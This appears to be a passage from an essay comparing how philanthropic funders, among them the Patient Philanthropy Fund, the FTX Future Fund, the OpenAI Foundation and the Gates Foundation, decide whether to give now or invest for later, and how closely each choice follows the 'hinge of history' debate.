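Moskovitz and Tuna decided to give away their fortune within their lifetimes years before MacAskill and Trammell began to argue about timing. Founders Pledge is the clearest case of a funder acting because of the debate. In January 2020, four months after MacAskill's forum post, Founders Pledge (2020) announced that it was considering a fund that could stay invested for centuries or millennia. Its staff wrote that the idea came "in large part" from Trammell's early work, MacAskill's post and the discussion that followed.

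### A fund that waits

The staff saw several advantages in waiting. A patient fund can buy claims on the future cheaply from impatient people, investors who can tolerate risk can earn higher returns, and donors gain time to learn. But later trustees might lose sight of the fund's purpose, or someone might seize the money. The staff also counted the hinge hypothesis as a reason not to set up the fund, since "we may be living at one of the most influential times in history". They were very uncertain but thought it more likely than not that a well-run fund would be among the best things a longtermist could support.

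A reader of the announcement was sceptical of all three advantages. Safe investments have typically returned between −1% and 2% a year after inflation, so the reader thought that most of what shares earn is payment for risk, not for waiting. If so, impatience could hardly account for the two percentage points a year that Trammell's example attributes to it. The reader also thought that people learn by doing. DVD players became cheap because early buyers paid high prices while manufacturers gained experience, and the cost of distributing bed nets fell in the same way. Learning by doing hardly weakens the later estimate that investing for ten years would do nine times as much good as giving now, because that estimate is for one donor with $1 million, whose gift has little effect on what everyone else learns. It would matter much more if most donors invested instead of giving now.

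The research that produced the estimate, summarised in Founders Pledge's *Investing to give*, begins with Benjamin Franklin, who left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia on the same terms, for investment over 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million.

The Patient Philanthropy Fund opened in late 2021 with $1 million from donors who included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Founders Pledge's launch statement, *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, credits Trammell's research as the inspiration, and Trammell joined the fund's management committee. The committee keeps the money in a low-fee global share index fund and gives away less than 1% of it each year until it sees an extraordinary need or opportunity. It may invest more widely once the fund reaches $10 million, which Hoeijmakers describes as roughly the size at which a fund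 can start to buy stakes in private companies. The fund will become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then.

The fund is a long way from either figure. According to Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024), donors had given £1.52 million by November 2024, and investment gains of 30% had raised this to £1.99 million. Founders Pledge then hoped to reach $10 million within a couple of years. Two years later, the fund holds £2.41 million, or $3.25 million. It would have to grow by about 25% a year to reach $10 million by its tenth anniversary, so it needs many new donors.

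Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* deliberately makes tiny grants to keep its committee in practice. It gave $2,000 in 2022 for an account of how philanthropists fund nuclear security, $2,000 in 2023 to a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, and $2,600 in 2024 to a British think tank that works on extreme risks. Its web page lists the 2025 grant as $5,393 to METR for its research on AI time horizons. The four grants total about $12,000.

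The summary of the fund's 2025 impact report mentions AI only to explain the METR grant, and presents a quiet year as "exactly what safeguarding the long-term future looks like". The 2024 review acknowledged that experts now expected advanced AI sooner and that some donors were rethinking the case for patience. It advised anyone who found AI more urgent to hedge by also supporting the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which Founders Pledge runs for donors who want to reduce such risks today. That fund granted $1.67 million to ten recipients in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025).

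Founders Pledge's donor guide, *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together*, suggests that donors who think we live in a short time of perils should prefer the fund that gives now, and those who expect the greatest danger later should prefer the fund that waits. It gives the example of two imaginary founders who both worry about AI. Alex thinks today's safety research will apply to far more powerful systems, so Alex puts 80% into giving now. Bo expects those systems to work differently and to arrive with little warning, at which point safety work might need enormous sums, so Bo puts 80% into waiting.

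The guide says that a donor who thinks one fund is even 2% better would do the most expected good by giving it everything, but it recommends splitting because nobody can be that sure. This is weak advice for a small donor, because diminishing returns are a reason to split only when a gift is large enough to fully pay for a fund's best projects.

Donors who expect AGI soon have a stronger reason to avoid the waiting fund if they think AGI will make money useless, because that risk can easily outweigh the returns on a share index. Donors who expect money to stay useful after AGI have more reason to wait. But an index fund holds AI companies only in proportion to their size, so it would capture only part of the gains that MacAskill and Davidson expect.

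In 2026 Founders Pledge still says the point when the money can do the most good "may be decades away". The fund relies only on the committee's judgement to recognise that point, so Lewis's objection to MacAskill, that a donor who waits for certainty may never spend, also applies to the fund.

### A fund that tried to spend fast

The FTX Future Fund, which drew most of its money from Bankman-Fried, opened in February 2022, a few months after the Patient Philanthropy Fund. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought it could give up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its staff were in a hurry because they were trying to learn how to give away a very large fortune. Their main goal for 2022 was to run "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models", and they wanted projects that could grow to use tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

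MacAskill, one of the four people on the team, still called himself unusually sympathetic to patient philanthropy in 2022. He did not think a hinge moment was dramatically more likely in the next decade than in the decade from 2072, but he wanted the effective altruism movement to give far more. Because returns diminish within each year, he thought even a patient donor should probably spend a few per cent a year. He counted recruiting as investment, and estimated that about $200 million spent on building the movement had brought in more than $30 billion. He also argued that organisations need time to become able to use large sums, and that donors who have built them can still decide later to hold the money back.

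He guessed that the fund would give about $300 million in 2022. At a 5% return, the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang, another FTX founder, would have earned about $1.5 billion a year, which implies a combined fortune of $30 billion. The fund would therefore have given away about 1% of the wealth behind it, a smaller share than Open Philanthropy gave that year.

By June the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI. It was testing three ways of finding projects:

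| Method | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Staff chose the projects | 25 | $73 million |
| More than 100 outsiders received budgets of their own | 168 | $31 million |
| Anyone could apply | 69 | $26 million |

Giving budgets to outsiders worked best because it found projects the staff would have missed and took little staff time, although more than half of these outsiders had not yet made a grant. The open call drew over 1,700 applications, and the staff funded 4% of them. Few applications came from the entrepreneurs the staff had hoped to attract, and fewer projects were massively scalable than they had expected. The fund had plenty of money but too few people with plans big enough to use it.

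In September the fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would test its assumptions about the future of AI. The fund cared about AI forecasts, but it announced the contest seven months after deciding to spend quickly.

ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reports that the Future Fund's staff had committed over $160 million by 1 September and the outsiders more than $50 million. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) gives a lower total of over $190 million, probably because it counts donations rather than commitments. According to the same article, people had expected the fund to provide up to 40% of all longtermist grants from effective altruists in 2022.

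The team resigned that November. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) traces the crisis to a report that FTX's sister company, Alameda Research, held too much of its wealth in FTT, a token issued by FTX. Such a token loses most of its value when people lose confidence in its issuer, and Alameda could not have sold so much of it at the market price. Forbes had put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion a few months earlier. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* estimates that the wealth committed to effective altruism peaked at close to $50 billion, so about half of it disappeared. Beckstead, who had led the fund, wrote that the AI prizes were now very unlikely to be paid, and said he was sorry for the people who had started work on their entries.

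FTX's collapse does not show that its Future Fund should have given money away faster. In *William_MacAskill's Quick takes*, MacAskill writes that he had no idea Bankman-Fried and others were misusing customers' money. Giving faster might only have passed more of that money to charities. MacAskill draws lessons about trust and governance rather than timing.

In Trammell's formula, the discount rate includes the chance that a donor's assets become worthless. If η is 1 and a donor whose wealth is in one volatile asset sees a 15% chance of collapse each year, on top of the usual 1%, the donor should spend 16% of the capital a year. If the donor sells the asset and buys a broad index fund, the spending rate falls back to 1%. A donor who wants to wait should therefore diversify first, as the Patient Philanthropy Fund has done.

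Diversifying can also be expensive. Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic, whose listing price in November 2026 valued it at about $1.4 trillion. But FTX's bankruptcy gave its creditors first claim on its assets, so charities could not count on any of the gain. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, suggests that AI shares could create the largest concentration of wealth aligned with effective altruism since FTX, which would expose charities to the same kind of risk.

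In 2020 a reader of Founders Pledge's announcement suggested using its Patient Philanthropy Fund, which saves money to spend later, as insurance in case Open Philanthropy's funding ended. The Future Fund's collapse two years later left many projects short of money, but the Patient Philanthropy Fund made no large grant. Founders Pledge wrote in 2024 that no need or opportunity since the launch had been big enough to require one. The fund could have done little anyway, since its whole capital was about 1% of what the Future Fund had committed.

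### Smaller funds for AI risk

Other funders of AI safety mostly pass money on soon after they receive it, so their donors make most of the timing decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund uses donations to make small grants, many of them to individuals. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and also runs the Emerging Challenges Fund, which is open to anyone. Longview presents speed as one of that fund's strengths, because its grantmakers can act on urgent opportunities within days. It also keeps a reserve to fund new requests for proposals over the next few months.

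Longview's grantmaking depended partly on the choices of larger funders. In 2022, the Future Fund gave it $15 million to distribute to projects on nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist causes.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mainly Tallinn's money, in regular grant rounds, and much of it goes to AI safety. Tallinn also gave to the Patient Philanthropy Fund, so he has supported both sides of the timing question. This is consistent if he sees the Patient Philanthropy Fund as cheap insurance. That fund's first $1 million came from several donors, so his share of it was small.

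### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, is the richest new funder in the field and one of the slowest to spend relative to its wealth. In March it announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year (Taylor 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). Claw Times (2026) puts its stake at about $130 billion, so $1 billion is about 0.8% of it. The share is nearer 0.5% if the foundation holds half of the roughly $370 billion that Ransohoff estimated for the new AI donors. A 5% payout requirement on $130 billion would come to $6.5 billion a year.

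Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, did not argue for saving. He described an organisation that was starting up and looking for an executive director, and it had previously given only a few million dollars. The foundation has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for what it calls AI resilience, which would take 25 years to spend at $1 billion a year. AI resilience covers the effects of AI on children, protection against biological threats, and the safety of AI models, so only part of the money will go to the risks that worry most people in the hinge debate.

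If the foundation followed Trammell's formula with η equal to 1, spending 0.8% a year would imply that it sees almost no chance of a deadline. That would be a strange belief for a foundation whose mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. A simpler explanation is that it is not yet ready to give more, as was true of Open Philanthropy in 2019.

One critic on the EA Forum rejects that excuse. He argues that the foundation could give $10 billion this year and much more in later years, and still have capital left. He says GiveWell, GiveDirectly and Coefficient Giving could all take large sums immediately while the foundation hires its own staff. He also argues that if an aligned superintelligence arrives before 2030, it can solve the remaining problems, and if everyone dies, the money will at least have helped some people first. Another forum user replies that good evidence on what works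 is scarce, that Open Philanthropy took years to learn how to give $1 billion a year, and that billions of dollars attract fraud, especially in AI safety. The critic answers that keeping waste below 10% is far easier than keeping it below 0.1%, and that the foundation has already hired a senior grantmaker from Coefficient Giving.

The critic has the better case on global health, where Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for a single year. The reply is stronger on AI safety, because the Future Fund was eager to spend but found few projects that could use tens of millions of dollars.

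### The Gates Foundation

In May 2025 Bill Gates promised that the Gates Foundation would spend about $10 billion a year until 2045 and then close. It had spent an average of $5 billion a year over the previous 25 years. By Karnofsky's figures, a foundation that closes in 20 years spends about 8% of its starting value a year, so Gates's plan needs about $125 billion at the start. That 8% is roughly twice the rate Karnofsky planned for Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants in 2023, and ten times the OpenAI Foundation's rate.

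*It's the end of philanthropy as we know it* (Sen, 2025) reports that foundations with a closing date are becoming more common, and describes a plan to wipe out several deadly diseases within two decades. Earlier industrial donors, such as Carnegie, Rockefeller and Ford, preferred foundations that would last forever. Una Osili, who studies philanthropy at Indiana University, told Sen that donors who built companies are used to seeing results quickly and want to measure them now. These reasons for closing a foundation do not depend on living at the hinge of history.

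Some donors choose a closing date because they fear value drift. One reader of Founders Pledge's 2020 announcement quoted a magazine article about the Ford Foundation, whose money came from the arch-conservative Henry Ford and ended up under liberal control. John Olin, a conservative donor who died in 1982, ordered that his own foundation eventually close so that the same could not happen to it. Trammell includes this risk in his discount rate, but Olin did not need a view about the importance of his century to act on it.

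### How closely each choice follows from the debate

| Funder | Choice about timing | Stated reason | Link to the hinge debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Philanthropy Fund | Invest, possibly for centuries, and give away under 1% a year | Investment growth, learning, and a reserve for extraordinary moments | Strong: its founders credit Trammell's work and MacAskill's post |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | Give now | Threats are near and donors can reduce them | Moderate: its donor guide cites the time of perils |
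| FTX Future Fund | Give $100 million to $1 billion in the first year | To test ways of giving very large sums | Weak: MacAskill helped to run it while doubting that the decade was special |
| Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund | Give as donations arrive | Some opportunities are urgent | Weak: the urgency concerns particular grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | Give at least $1 billion in a year, under 1% of its stake | It is still building its programmes | None stated: its critics are the ones who cite AI timelines |
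| Gates Foundation | Give about $10 billion a year and close in 2045 | To defeat particular diseases within two decades | None |
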